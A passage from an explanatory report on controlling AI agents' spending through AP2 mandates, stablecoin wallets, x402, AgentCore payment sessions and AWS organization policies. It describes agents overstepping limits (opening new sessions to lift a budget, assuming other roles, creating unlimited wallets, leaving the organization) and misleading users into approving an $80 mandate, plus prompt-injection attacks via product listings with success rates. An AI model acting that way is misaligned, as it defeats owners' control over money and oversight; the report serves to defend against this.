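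AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary checkout page can often replace signed mandates when the user is present, because she approves the finished purchase herself. Mandates are more useful when she isn't there.

### Two tickets without the user

Now suppose the tickets aren't on sale yet. The user asks the agent to buy two for under $200 when they become available. Before she leaves, the agent drafts two open mandates, and she approves them on the trusted surface, which signs them with her key or the agent provider's.

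The open checkout mandate lists the merchants and ticket types the user will accept, and sets the quantity at two. The merchant must reject a basket with one ticket, three tickets, or two tickets and a parking pass. The open payment mandate sets the maximum amount and the permitted payees, and contains the digest of the open checkout mandate. Both mandates include the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.

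The agent has to write the condition "under $200" as a maximum of 19,999 cents, because AP2's maximum includes the amount itself. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines this maximum as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and its example of a total budget appears to be in dollars. A developer who confuses the units could set a limit a hundred times too high. AP2 also identifies acceptable items by product number, so the user can't simply ask for seats near the stage. Somebody has to list the ticket types that qualify, and if the agent does, the user has to check the list.

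When the tickets go on sale, the merchant signs a checkout for $180 as before. The agent then signs closed versions of both mandates with its own key. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures and the conditions before it issues a token. The provider would refuse if the price were $210. The merchant checks the open and closed checkout mandates in the same way, and the processor checks that the payment belongs to those checkout mandates.

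A company must refuse a purchase that the mandate doesn't allow, and that refusal is final. The company must also refuse if it doesn't recognize a condition in the mandate or can't tell whether the purchase meets that condition, but it can then ask for the user to come back and approve the finalized purchase herself.

### Key binding

An open mandate may exist for weeks, so somebody could copy it. AP2 uses key binding to guard against misuse of the copy. The open mandate names the agent's public key, and a closed mandate is valid only if its author signed it with the matching private key. A thief who copies the open mandate but not the private key can't complete a purchase.

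A copied closed mandate should also be useless. It contains the digest of one checkout, so it wouldn't match another merchant's, and the original merchant should refuse to accept it twice. These protections don't stop a hijacked agent, because it still has the right key.

### Several merchants under one mandate

An open mandate can list several merchants, and the agent may buy from any of them. The agent may buy only once unless the mandate permits repeat purchases. After submitting a closed mandate, it must not submit another under the same open mandate unless it receives a signed rejection of the first.

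Enforcement of this rule depends mainly on the agent's own software. AP2 requires an ordinary program around the model to avoid signing twice and to keep the receipts where the model can't alter them. Credential providers, networks and processors may refuse a second payment, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A hijacked agent that controlled its own signing program could therefore buy a $180 pair from each of two merchants. Neither merchant would know about the other sale, and the user would spend $360 under a mandate for less than $200.

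For repeat purchases, AP2 has one condition that sets how often the agent may pay and another that sets a total budget. The laboratory could use them for its $500 monthly allowance, but a "monthly" mandate allows only one payment a month. To allow more, the laboratory would need to sign a new mandate each month that permits payments on demand, with a budget of $500 and an expiry date at the end of the month.

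AP2 requires a running total for such a budget but doesn't specify who keeps it. The credential provider is the natural choice because it checks each payment before releasing a token. But if a mandate allows payment from wallets at two providers, one total would have to cover both.

### Canceling a mandate

AP2 relies on expiry times and has no procedure for telling merchants and credential providers that a user has canceled an open mandate. In the documentation's examples, open mandates expire after an hour, which is too short for an agent that has to wait until next month to buy tickets. AP2 recommends that the agent's software let users manage their active mandates, but a user can't rely on a hijacked agent to delete one. Blocking the payment method at the credential provider or the bank would be safer, though it would also stop other purchases that use that method.

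### Who holds the signing key

The agent can't raise the limit in a mandate after the user signs it, because any change would invalidate the signature. The agent could still raise its limit by getting a new mandate, so the owner's control depends on who can sign one.

AP2 allows two arrangements for signing a mandate. In one, a bank or another issuer gives the user a digital credential, and the wallet that holds it signs for her. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs on her behalf after she approves the mandate on its screen. The second is simpler to set up, but merchants and payment companies have to trust the agent's provider. AP2 requires the provider to keep its signing key away from the agent. An agent that could use the key could sign its own mandate for any amount, and everyone else would accept the signature as proof of the user's consent.

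The agent's own key is less dangerous. AP2 suggests having an ordinary program check each closed mandate before signing it, so that the model never uses the key directly. Even if the model gained free use of the key, it couldn't make a valid payment above the user's limit, although it could try to use the same mandate twice.

### Misleading the user

The agent writes the mandate that the user sees on the trusted surface, so it may not need her key if it can get her to approve the wrong mandate. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates how this could happen. A user asks for one camera at no more than $50. The merchant's terms state that the purchase may need authorization for up to $80 and that the payee will be determined at checkout. The agent should flag both terms as departures from her request, but an earlier change to its instructions lets it accept them.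 It drafts an open mandate with a maximum of $80 and no restriction on the payee.

The screen shows the $80 ceiling but presents it as headroom for a $50 purchase. The user approves it, and the merchant later charges $80. Every signature is valid, and nothing was hidden from her. Aviv and colleagues' list of threats separately includes a worse variant, in which the screen shows $50 and the system signs for $80.

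They suggest that the trusted surface should show the exact maximum, state plainly when the payee is unrestricted, and refuse to sign for more than the user's limit. The refusal works only if the trusted surface gets the limit directly from the user, not through the agent.

### Security tests of AP2 shopping agents

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi et al., 2026) described the first published attacks on an AP2 shopping agent, in which injected text could change which products the agent preferred and make it disclose another customer's data. According to Louck and colleagues, the test consisted of ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes, with no comparison runs without an attack. It shows that such attacks are possible but gives little evidence of how often they work.

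Louck and colleagues ran a larger test on the sample software that Google supplies with version 0.2. They used one of its two shopping agents and a simulated wallet with 51 fictional customers. The attacker controlled only the text in a merchant's product listings.

| What the attacker wanted the agent to do | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Look up another customer's payment methods | 50 | 90% |
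| Put something in the basket that didn't match the listing | 50 | 56% |
| Choose a more expensive product | 90 | 73.3% |

The first two rates are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the small model that the samples use by default, and the third is for its successor. The researchers improved the wording of the first two attacks over three rounds, and the table gives the final round. In the first round, the rates were 32% and 14%. The final figures therefore show what a persistent attacker can achieve against a small model, but not how often a shopper would meet such an attack or notice a wrong basket before approving it.

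The third attack uses a false claim, for example that the cheaper product has been discontinued and the more expensive one replaces it. It is the hardest to stop because the text contains no instruction that a model could learn to refuse. The attack worked between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time on 17 Google models and 41.1% of the time on GPT-5.5, but only 1.2% of the time on Claude Opus 5, which tended to check the claim or decline to recommend the unfamiliar product. The difference suggests that training can help, although the companies that publish a protocol can't choose which model each agent uses.

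Signatures prevented none of these attacks, because the agent and merchant signed whatever the attack had produced. Conditions in the mandate can block some of them, but the tested agent, which Google designed for purchases with the user present, left those conditions empty. Louck and colleagues then ran AP2's payee and amount checks on the results of similar attacks on 27 models. A list of approved payees rejected all 634 payments that attackers had redirected. A maximum equal to the expected price rejected all 534 inflated prices, but it accepted all 597 baskets with an extra item, because the total hadn't changed. AP2 also has a condition on the items, which wasn't tested here but should reject those baskets.

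A tight maximum also rejected every purchase of a more expensive product, but a generous one didn't. If a suitable pair of tickets costs $120, a user's limit of $200 won't stop an attacker from steering the agent to a pair for $190.

Louck and colleagues propose extra checks that tie each lookup of payment methods to the user's own session and compare each basket with the listing. These blocked the first two kinds of attack without rejecting any legitimate purchases. If the user has set no budget, their software also asks her to confirm any product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one. This caught all 68 successful attacks of the third kind that they tested it on, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product for which the user had set no budget.

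Google accepted the report about payment methods as a bug of moderate severity and had assigned an engineer to fix it.

Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to AP2 as a whole and rated eight as high risk in at least one of five ways of deploying it. They demonstrated all eight on their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine. Several of the eight arise when merchants and agents share tools or a payment platform. In one demonstration, a small merchant on such a platform tries to get payment tokens that belong to a rival store's customers. The ratings assume no added defenses, so a careful deployment should be safer.

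### Merchants that don't ask for a mandate

A mandate restricts an agent only where someone requires one. An agent that also has an ordinary card number can use it at any shop that doesn't support AP2. Even within AP2, a merchant may reply that it doesn't accept mandates, and the agent's software may then fall back to an ordinary checkout.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) prevents this fallback within a single checkout. UCP is a shopping standard that covers a purchase from the catalog to the order, and AP2 is an optional extension of it. The merchant and the company that runs the agent each publish a list of the features they support. If both lists include AP2, neither side may go back to an unprotected checkout for the rest of the session. The merchant must sign its checkout and reject any attempt to complete it without a checkout mandate. It must also confirm that the mandate contains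 the merchant's valid signature and that the items and total still match.

Signed mandates protect the owner only if AP2 is active. Aviv and colleagues identify eight high-risk threats, including an attack on agents that communicate through Google's Agent2Agent protocol, in which a mismatch between the two sides silently switches AP2 off. An owner can guard against this by giving the agent no means of payment except tokens that require a mandate.

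### Evidence in disputes

The same record can prevent some problems and only document others. In the ticket example:

| Problem | What can stop it | What the records show afterward |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant tries to charge $195 for the $180 tickets | The credential provider and processor check the amount | The price that the merchant signed |
| A thief copies the open mandate | The thief doesn't have the agent's key | Nobody completed a purchase with the copy |
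| The agent buys a second pair elsewhere | A payment company, if it chooses to check | Two purchases under a mandate for one |
| The agent buys poor seats for $199 | Nothing, if the mandate allows those seats | The purchase met the user's conditions |
| The tickets never arrive | Nothing in AP2 | What the merchant agreed to supply |

In the case of the poor seats, the record helps the merchant and counts against the user.

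To use mandates in a dispute, someone has to collect both mandates and both receipts, check the signatures, and recompute the digests to confirm that all four belong to the same purchase. The bank may not have all four. The agent and the merchant hold the checkout mandate, and AP2 provides no automatic way to request it and doesn't set how long anyone must keep it. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, is working on this problem and has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would give the companies involved in a payment access to what the consumer authorized.

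Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that resolving a dispute requires establishing, among other things, what the user authorized and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. He says AP2 defines the user's consent and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent turns it into evidence.

### Who bears the loss

AP2 doesn't specify who pays for a mistake. Its stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks set their own liability rules. Until they do, who pays depends on the networks' existing rules, the user's contract with her bank, and consumer law.

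In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. A use is unauthorized only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit from it. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers, a payment is not considered unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorized. Congress wrote both laws with people in mind, so it is uncertain how they apply to an AI agent.

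An open mandate is strong evidence that the agent had authority. A user whose agent bought poor seats for $199 would find it hard to call the payment unauthorized. She has a better argument against the charge for the second pair, because the mandate covered only one purchase, but the bank could reply that she had given the agent apparent authority to buy. If the tickets never arrive, she can dispute a credit card charge as usual, and the merchant's signature helps her show what it promised. The laboratory would have less protection, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers only consumers' accounts.

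Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank's record of a payment is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized it. A valid signature on a mandate might not be enough either, especially if the agent's provider signed it for the customer. The bank might also need evidence of what the screen showed and how the customer consented. Aviv and colleagues list the lack of such records among the threats to AP2.

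## Stablecoin wallets and cloud providers' payment services

An AP2 mandate records what a user authorized, but a bank or card network still decides whether to move the money. A stablecoin transfer needs only the payer's signature. Stablecoins exist on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. The ledger records each address's balance, and each ordinary address has one private key. The network carries out any transfer signed with that key if the balance covers it.

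### What the private key controls

If the laboratory puts $500 in a stablecoin wallet and gives its agent the private key, the agent can buy a dataset for $20 or send all $500 to a stranger in one transfer. An ordinary address has no settings page for a spending limit and no separate administrator login that the laboratory could withhold from the agent. The key gives the agent full control of the money, but the laboratory remains legally responsible for what the agent does with it.

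The laboratory also can't revoke the key, because an ordinary address keeps the same key permanently. To cut off the agent, the laboratory has to use its own copy of the key to move the money to a new address before the agent or a thief moves it. The stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze an address, but a thief can empty a wallet in seconds. The network has no equivalent of a card dispute, so the laboratory can recover a mistaken payment only if the recipient agrees to return it.

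The only remaining limit is the wallet's balance. An agent can't spend more than $500 from a wallet that holds $500, so the balance is a reliable cap unless a program refills the wallet whenever it runs low.

### Keeping the key from the agent

The owner can leave the wallet's key with a custodian, a company that signs payments for its customers. The agent's software proposes a payment, and the custodian signs it if it meets the owner's rules. The agent never has the key, so it can't reveal it. Its software needs a secret to identify itself to the custodian, and a thief could steal that secret. But the custodian can still refuse to send the whole balance to a stranger, and the owner can cancel the secret without moving any money.

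Other arrangements enforce the limit on the blockchain. *SoK*, the survey of payments between agents, classifies them by where the check takes place. With a token allowance, the program that manages the stablecoin records that the agent's address may transfer up to $500 from the laboratory's address. The agent signs with its own key, and the program subtracts each transfer from the allowance. The allowance doesn't renew each month. It limits only the amount, so a hijacked agent could send all $500 to an attacker. If the laboratory lowers the allowance from $500 to $200, an agent that sees the change coming can spend $500 just before it takes effect and another $200 afterward.

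A smart-contract wallet can apply more detailed rules. A program on the blockchain holds the money and checks every payment before making it. Under ERC-4337, a standard for such wallets on the Ethereum blockchain, the wallet's program decides which signatures and conditions to accept. The owner can therefore register a second key for the agent, called a session key, that works only for certain payments and until a set time. For example, the laboratory could let the agent use a session key to pay three data sellers up to $50 at a time and $500 in total before the end of the month. The laboratory keeps the main key and can use it to cancel the session key.

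| Arrangement | What the agent has | Who applies the limit | What a thief could spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wallet | The private key | Nobody | The whole balance |
| Custodian | A secret for requesting signatures | The custodian | Whatever the custodian's rules allow, until the owner cancels the secret |
| Token allowance | Its own key | The stablecoin's program | The rest of the allowance |
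| Smart-contract wallet | A session key | The wallet's program | Whatever the session key allows, until it expires or the owner cancels it |

*SoK* lists cumulative limits among the rules that a programmable wallet can apply, but later contradicts this by criticizing all such rules for judging each payment in isolation. A wallet program can keep a running total. It also avoids the race between parallel payments, because the blockchain processes the wallet's payments one after another. The criticism still applies to groups of agents that each stay within their own limits but together spend more than the owner intended.

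### One x402 payment

A web server can answer a request with status code 402, which means "Payment Required." The x402 protocol uses this code to let software pay for a web page or a piece of data as it requests it. AWS's *Process a payment* gives an example with a price of 100,000 units of USDC, a stablecoin pegged to the dollar. One unit is a millionth of a dollar, so the price is ten cents. The payment proceeds as follows:

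1. The agent's software requests the data from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, which are the amount, the stablecoin, the blockchain, the seller's address and a time limit of 300 seconds.
3. The wallet software checks the price against the agent's budget and signs an authorization for the transfer.
4. The agent's software repeats the request with the signed authorization attached.
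5. The seller or a company called a facilitator checks the authorization and submits the transfer to the blockchain. Once the transfer is on the ledger, the seller sends the data.

The facilitator can also pay the blockchain's transaction fee and recover it from the parties. It can't redirect the ten cents to itself, because the signature covers the amount and the recipient.

A fixed price doesn't suit purchases whose cost isn't known in advance, such as calls to a language model. x402 therefore has a second scheme, "upto", in which the agent signs for a maximum and the seller charges for what the agent used. The seller measures the usage, so a dishonest seller could charge the maximum every time. The owner also has to reserve the full maximum.

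The agent learns the seller's address from whichever server answers its request. *SoK* warns that attackers can set up counterfeit services or register misspelled domain names, so an agent can make a valid payment to the wrong party. Even the right seller may take the money and send nothing, because ordinary x402 does not link payment to the work. *SoK* describes a proposed system, A402, that would complete the payment only when the seller releases a secret that depends on having done the work. An owner may not mind losing ten cents, but the same risk applies to larger purchases.

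### Sellers that ask for no account

An x402 seller may not need to know who its customer is. The signed payment is enough, so the agent doesn't have to register, choose a password or store a card. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* presents this as a convenience for developers, who would otherwise have to set up billing separately with every provider their agents use.

When an agent buys without an account, it can't take over the account's recovery mailbox or leave behind a subscription that keeps charging. But the owner also has no account to close and can't ask the seller to cap the agent's purchases, so any limit has to be set in the wallet.

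A spending limit may also be the only limit on what an agent buys. AWS suggests that agents could use such payments to rent storage or to pay for AI models by the token. Its service offers a catalog of more than 10,000 paid services, run by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. If the laboratory's cloud account allows only one machine, the agent might get around that limit by using its dataset budget to buy more computing from a seller in the catalog.

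A wallet may not need an identified customer. Gong writes that software must pass account opening and identity checks before it can trade in conventional finance, whereas an address controlled by software can already trade on a blockchain. An agent could therefore create its own wallet, which would not be subject to any of the owner's limits.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has built a product for these payments into Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for building and running agents. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) announced a preview on May 7, 2026. The product became generally available on August 18, according to AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026).

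AgentCore works with wallets hosted by Coinbase or by Privy, a wallet company owned by Stripe, and doesn't give the agent a private key. AWS's *AgentCore payments quick start* describes the setup. The developer stores credentials for the wallet provider with AWS, connects them to a "payment manager" and creates a wallet for the user. The user then authorizes the agent to spend from the wallet and puts money in it. Finally, the developer opens a payment session, a period in which the agent may spend up to a set amount.

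HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, a repost of an AWS article from the preview period, explains how this keeps ownership with the user. She adds money on the wallet provider's own website, which the agent can't operate through AgentCore, so her card details never reach the agent. She can withdraw the money or revoke the agent's permission at any time.

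This protection depends on keeping the agent out of the user's account with the wallet provider. In AWS's sample code, the developer links the wallet to an email address. If the provider sends login codes to that address, the agent must not be able to read the mailbox.

### The payment session

Every AgentCore payment must belong to a session. In an example from AWS's *Create a payment session*, the session lasts 60 minutes and has a budget of $100. When the agent receives a 402 response, AgentCore compares the price with the remaining budget. If the budget covers the price, AgentCore deducts it, uses the stored credentials to get the payment signed, and returns the signed authorization for the agent's software to send to the seller. AgentCore refuses the payment if the price exceeds the remaining budget or the session has expired.

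AgentCore restores the deducted amount to the budget if signing fails. A successful signature allows the seller to collect the money, but the seller might never do so. AWS doesn't promise to restore the budget in that case, so the payment presumably still counts as spent. This is the safer rule, because the seller may collect until the authorization expires. For the same reason, closing a session stops new payments but not necessarily those that the agent has already signed.

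The budget is optional. If the developer sets only an expiry time, the agent can spend the wallet's whole balance before the session ends. Each budget also covers only one session, so the laboratory could open 60 sessions of $10 in a month and spend $600 without any session exceeding its limit. To keep monthly spending to $500, the laboratory needs the program that opens sessions to keep a monthly total, or it can put only $500 a month into the wallet.

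The second method also covers payments that bypass AgentCore. Once the user has authorized spending, someone who stole the developer's credentials could probably ask the wallet provider for signatures directly, and the session's budget wouldn't apply. AWS reduces this risk by keeping the credentials in an encrypted store and out of the agent's code.

### Payments that the model doesn't choose

AWS's plugin for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, makes payments automatically by default. In AWS's example, a user tells an agent to open a web page with a market summary. The model requests the page, and the server replies with code 402. The plugin then pays and requests the page again, without a payment instruction from the model.

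This saves the model a step, but an attacker no longer has to persuade the model to pay anyone. He can set up a page that charges $9 and get the agent to visit it, perhaps through a link in a document the agent is reading. A model trained to be suspicious of payment requests may never see one. The session's budget limits the loss, but a $10 budget would still allow the $9 payment.

A developer can turn off automatic payments and have a person or another program approve each one. AWS also recommends offering paid services through its gateway, which can restrict the agent to known sellers, while the session limits how much the agent spends. This works only if the agent has no other web tool that can reach a paid page.

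The plugin also gives the model tools for looking up its wallets and the session's budget and expiry time. An agent that can see it has 40 cents left can choose a cheaper source instead of discovering the limit when a payment fails. These tools only read information, so they don't let the agent change its budget.

### The four roles

AgentCore's session budget is useful only if the agent can't open sessions, so AWS's *IAM roles for AgentCore payments* divides the work among four roles.

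| Role | Who uses it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | The person who sets up the service | Managing payment managers, connections to wallet providers and stored credentials |
| Agent developer | A person, or an ordinary program without a language model | Creating and deleting wallets and sessions |
| Payment execution | The program that pays for the agent | Paying, and reading the details of a wallet or session |
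| Service role | AgentCore itself | Retrieving credentials during a payment |

AWS now counts five roles, but the fifth is a permission that lets the administrator subscribe to Coinbase's wallets.

The division is a modern version of the purchasing department's rule that whoever sets the limits shouldn't spend under them. AWS adds an explicit denial to the developer role, so that it can't pay even if someone later gives it broader permissions. (In AWS, a denial overrides any permission.)

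The sample policy for the payment role doesn't grant permission to create sessions, but it has no matching rule that explicitly denies it. If an administrator attached a broader policy to this role to get past an error message, the agent could gain that permission without anyone noticing. An owner can prevent this by adding an explicit denial to the role.

Separate roles also don't help if the agent can use both. AWS's standard setup lets any identity in the company's account take on the administrator, developer or payment role, provided its own permissions allow this. An agent with broad permissions could take on the developer role, open a session, and then switch to the payment role to spend the money. The denial wouldn't stop it, because it applies only while the agent is using the developer role. The owner has to make sure the agent's identity can take on the payment role but not the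 other two.

The sample policy for the payment role also covers every payment manager in the account. If the laboratory ran several agents this way, an agent that learned the identifiers of another's session and wallet might be able to spend the other's budget. Giving each agent its own payment manager, and a role that works only with that manager, would reduce this risk.

### How a $10 session becomes $1,000

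AWS warns customers not to give one role permission both to create sessions and to pay. Suppose the laboratory ignores this advice and opens a $10 session for an agent buying market data, with $500 in the wallet. After spending $9.95, the agent tries to buy another ten-cent report, and AgentCore rejects the payment.

The agent's role also permits it to create sessions, so it opens one with a budget of $1,000 and buys the report. AgentCore allows the ten-cent payment because the new session is valid and the payment is within its budget. The agent hasn't changed the old session's limit, but that limit no longer restricts its spending. It can now spend the remaining $489.95 in the wallet, and more if the laboratory adds money.

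The agent can do this without bad intentions. A model told to finish a market report may treat the refusal as a technical error, search the service's documentation for a fix, and find the command that creates a session. With separate roles, the command fails, and a person or an ordinary program has to decide whether the agent gets more money.

That program can still undo the separation. In AWS's sample code, when a payment fails because the session needs configuring, the application supplies the identifier of a new session and tells the agent to try again. A developer who handled an exhausted budget in the same way would give the agent a new allowance whenever the last one ran out. The agent could then get as many sessions as it wanted by spending, even without permission to create them.

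AWS also offers shortcuts that make the two powers easier to combine. Its command-line tool has an "auto-session" option that creates or reuses a session with a default limit when someone starts an agent. The quick start sets that default at $5. The agent doesn't need the power to create sessions, because the person who starts it uses theirs. But an agent with a shell on the same machine could use the developer's credentials to run the command itself.

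Another shortcut is a set of instructions that an AI coding agent can follow to create the payment manager, the wallet and the session. The agent pauses twice for a person, once to connect the wallet provider and once to authorize the wallet and add money. This is a reasonable way to set up payments for a different agent. But if the coding agent keeps the same credentials and later buys services for its own work, it can set its own budget, up to the wallet's balance.

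### The Machine Payments Protocol

The Paypers reports that AgentCore payments, on becoming generally available, added support for the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe wrote with the blockchain company Tempo. MPP also starts with a 402 response. The seller's server sends a "challenge" stating the price and accepted means of payment, the agent's software returns a signed credential, and the seller replies with a receipt. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the agent's software passes the challenge to AgentCore unchanged. AgentCore checks the session's budget before signing, as it does with x402.

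MPP works with more than one means of payment and can combine many small purchases. Apify's *How agents pay for things with Machine Payments Protocol (MPP)* explains that an agent can authorize a budget with a seller once and then send a signed voucher for each purchase. Only the net amount goes to the blockchain at the end. This arrangement is also called a session, but an MPP session covers one seller, whereas an AgentCore session can cover payments to many. As with Mastercard's vouchers, commitments to several sellers could together exceed the laboratory's $500 unless the wallet or another service limits the total.

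MPP leaves such limits to the provider of each payment method. Its guide to managing agents' spending advises developers to use that method's controls.

MPP also lists an integration with another cloud company's platform, Cloudflare Agents. An owner who runs agents on both AgentCore and Cloudflare Agents would have to set limits on each, because an AgentCore session covers only payments made through AgentCore.

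## Cloud organization policies and service quotas

An AgentCore session limits what an agent pays other sellers, but not what it uses in its owner's cloud account. When the laboratory's agent starts a machine in the laboratory's AWS account, AWS adds the cost to the monthly bill, so the session's limit doesn't apply. The laboratory can limit this use with organization policies, which restrict what anyone in an account may do, and service quotas, which cap how much the account may run at once.

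### Accounts, units and roles

An AWS organization joins several accounts that belong to one customer. The customer sets the organization's rules from the management account, which also pays the bill for every account. The rest are member accounts, which the customer can group into organizational units. The organization is a tree, with a root at the top, units below it and accounts at the bottom. Within each account, people and programs act through users and roles.

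Suppose only the laboratory's director can log in to the management account. The agent has a member account in a unit called Agents and uses a role there that lets it start machines and store files.

The director can attach a service control policy to the root, an organizational unit or a single account, and it applies to every member account from that point down. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that such a policy limits the permissions an account's users and roles can have but never grants any. These policies work only in organizations with all features turned on, so a company that joined its accounts just to receive a single bill can't use them.

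### How AWS decides a request

When the agent asks to start a machine, AWS first checks every policy that applies to the request for an explicit denial. If it finds even one, it refuses the request, whatever the other policies allow (AWS, 2025). If it finds none, it still refuses unless the role's own policy allows the action and the service control policies allow it at every level from the root to the account.

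Let *R* be the set of actions that the role's policy allows, and let *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ be the sets that the service control policies allow at the root, the unit and the account. Let *D* be everything that any of these policies explicitly denies. The agent may then perform the actions in

(*R* ∩ *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ *S*₃) − *D*.

For example, the agent's role may allow it to start any machine, while a policy on the Agents unit denies machines with graphics processors (GPUs), which are expensive. AWS then refuses the agent's request for a GPU machine. If the agent gave its role permission to do everything, *R* would grow but *D* would stay the same, so AWS would still refuse.

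Owners can easily make mistakes with policies that allow actions, because policies at the same level add up. In an example from AWS's *SCP evaluation*, one policy at the root allows two services, another allows two more, and accounts below can use all four. By default, AWS attaches a policy called FullAWSAccess, which allows everything, to each root, unit and account. If the laboratory adds a policy that allows only small machines but leaves FullAWSAccess beside it, the new policy restricts nothing. The laboratory has to remove FullAWSAccess or write its restrictions as denials.

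### Why an account's administrator can't lift the policy

The administrator of a member account can give themselves every permission in the account, but a service control policy belongs to the organization. It applies even to the account's root user, the original login that otherwise has full access. An agent could therefore take over its whole account and still be unable to change the policy. Few of the payment limits would still work after such a takeover, since most depend on keeping the agent out of the account's settings.

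The agent could escape a service control policy by removing its account from the organization. AWS offers a sample policy that denies this action. If the agent got into the management account, it could also edit the policy or turn off service control policies entirely. Turning them off detaches every one in the organization, and turning them back on restores only FullAWSAccess, so an administrator would have to reattach the others by hand.

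### Permissions boundaries

A permissions boundary works like a service control policy for one user or role. It adds another set, *B*, to the intersection, so the user or role can do only what both its own policy and its boundary allow.

Boundaries are useful when an agent has to create roles itself, for instance to give a program on a new machine access to some files. Without a boundary, it could create a role more powerful than its own and use that. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of an administrator, María, who lets her colleague Zhang create users only if he attaches a boundary she has written. Zhang forgets, and AWS refuses to create the user until he tries again with the boundary. The new user, Nikhil, can't manage other users even though his policy permits it, because his boundary doesn't.

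The example also shows how an agent in Zhang's place could gain access it wasn't given. Zhang can't read the company's stored files, but the boundary María set for new users allows them to. He could create a user with access to the files and then issue himself that user's access key. AWS acknowledges that María is in effect trusting Zhang with the files. The boundary for roles that an agent creates should therefore be no wider than the agent's own.

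Some resources have their own policies, which can give a user access that his boundary doesn't include. They can't bypass a service control policy in this way. If the policy on a stored password gives Nikhil access, he can read it even though his boundary doesn't mention passwords. The boundary would stop him only if it explicitly denied him access.

In a guide to agents that use its cloud, AWS warns that developers often run coding agents with their own administrator credentials, which they were given because they could be trusted to use judgment. AWS can mark requests that come through the tool servers it runs for agents, so a policy can forbid an agent to delete files while still allowing its developer to delete them under the same role. But an agent with shell access can avoid this rule by sending the request directly to AWS, without the mark. Permissions boundaries and service control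 policies apply whether or not the request goes through those servers.

### A policy for the laboratory's agent account

The laboratory could attach a policy with five lines to the Agents unit. All five are denials, so it can leave FullAWSAccess in place.

| Line | What AWS refuses | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Any action outside Northern Virginia, except in services that have no region | Nobody |
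| Machine type | Starting any machine except four small types, or changing the type of an existing machine | Nobody |
| Membership | Leaving the organization or closing the account | Nobody |
| Protected roles | Creating, changing or deleting the laboratory's administrator role | The administrator role itself |
| Quotas | Requesting a higher quota, turning on automatic increases or opening a support case | The administrator role |

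A region is a group of data centers in one area. The first line needs its exception because some services, such as the one that manages roles, aren't tied to any region, and blocking them could stop the account from working.

The four permitted machine types are T3 "micro" to "large", which have two virtual processors each. The line also forbids changing a machine's type, because otherwise the agent could start a permitted machine, stop it and convert it to a larger type that isn't permitted.

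The administrator role lets a person enter the agent's account to shut things down. If the agent could edit the list of who may use that role, it could add itself and gain the exemption in the last line. If it could delete the role, it could lock out the laboratory's staff.

The last line covers two ways an agent can request a higher quota, through the Service Quotas tool or by opening a support case of the kind described in AWS's *Request a service quota increase*. Denying only support cases wouldn't be enough, because if a Service Quotas request requires a case, the tool opens it through a service-linked role (a role that an AWS service uses for its own work). Service control policies don't apply to service-linked roles.

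### Two published policies

AWS writes the policies itself for customers of a new, simplified version of its cloud, which was still in limited release in September 2026. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* gives their full text. The UK government's NDX:Try keeps a pool of AWS accounts for experiments, and its *Service Control Policies*, from March 2026, summarizes the 19 policies in its organization.

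| Subject | AWS's managed policies | NDX:Try's sandbox accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | One chosen region, with a limited set of services in two others | Northern Virginia and Oregon |
| Machine types | No restriction until the project nears its spend limit | 15 small and medium types |
| Leaving the organization | Denied, along with closing the account | Denied by name only in a policy for other accounts |
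| Protected roles | Only AWS's own management role may change them | Only the programme's administrators and automated tools may change them |
| Quota requests | Not denied | Not mentioned |

AWS's policies mainly protect the structure of the organization. They also deny changes to the account's primary email address, which receives password-reset messages. Activating advanced features removes this denial, so an owner who activates them has to add it back. UCSB Campus Cloud's *AWS Guardrails* describes a stricter approach at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where a central team holds the root credentials of every account and users have to file a ticket justifying any exception they need.

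The UK policies are a better model for limiting cost. Besides restricting machine types, they block disks above 500 gigabytes, advance purchases of machine time, and training jobs for AI models. They also permit only about 140 services, chosen because a cleanup program can delete whatever users create in them. An agent in such an account therefore can't create resources that the program can't delete.

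A service control policy evaluates each request separately and doesn't track totals. NDX:Try limits a group of automatically managed machines to ten, but a user can still create a second group of ten, so only a quota limits the total. The summary also lists no cost restrictions for accounts in the "Frozen" state, so moving an account from "Active" to "Frozen" removes the limit on machine types. Freezing an account therefore requires another measure, such as taking away users' logins.

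All three organizations make an exception to their region rules for Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to AI models. The policies from AWS and NDX:Try allow calls to models in any region, and the university allows them in two regions that it otherwise blocks. The exception makes it easier to use models that are available only in certain regions, but calls to models may be one of an agent's largest costs. NDX:Try compensates by blocking Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and leaving cheaper ones available.

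### What a quota counts

A service quota is the maximum number of resources or operations that AWS allows in an account or in one region of an account. A request to start a machine on EC2, the part of AWS that rents out machines, fails if it would exceed the quota, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*.

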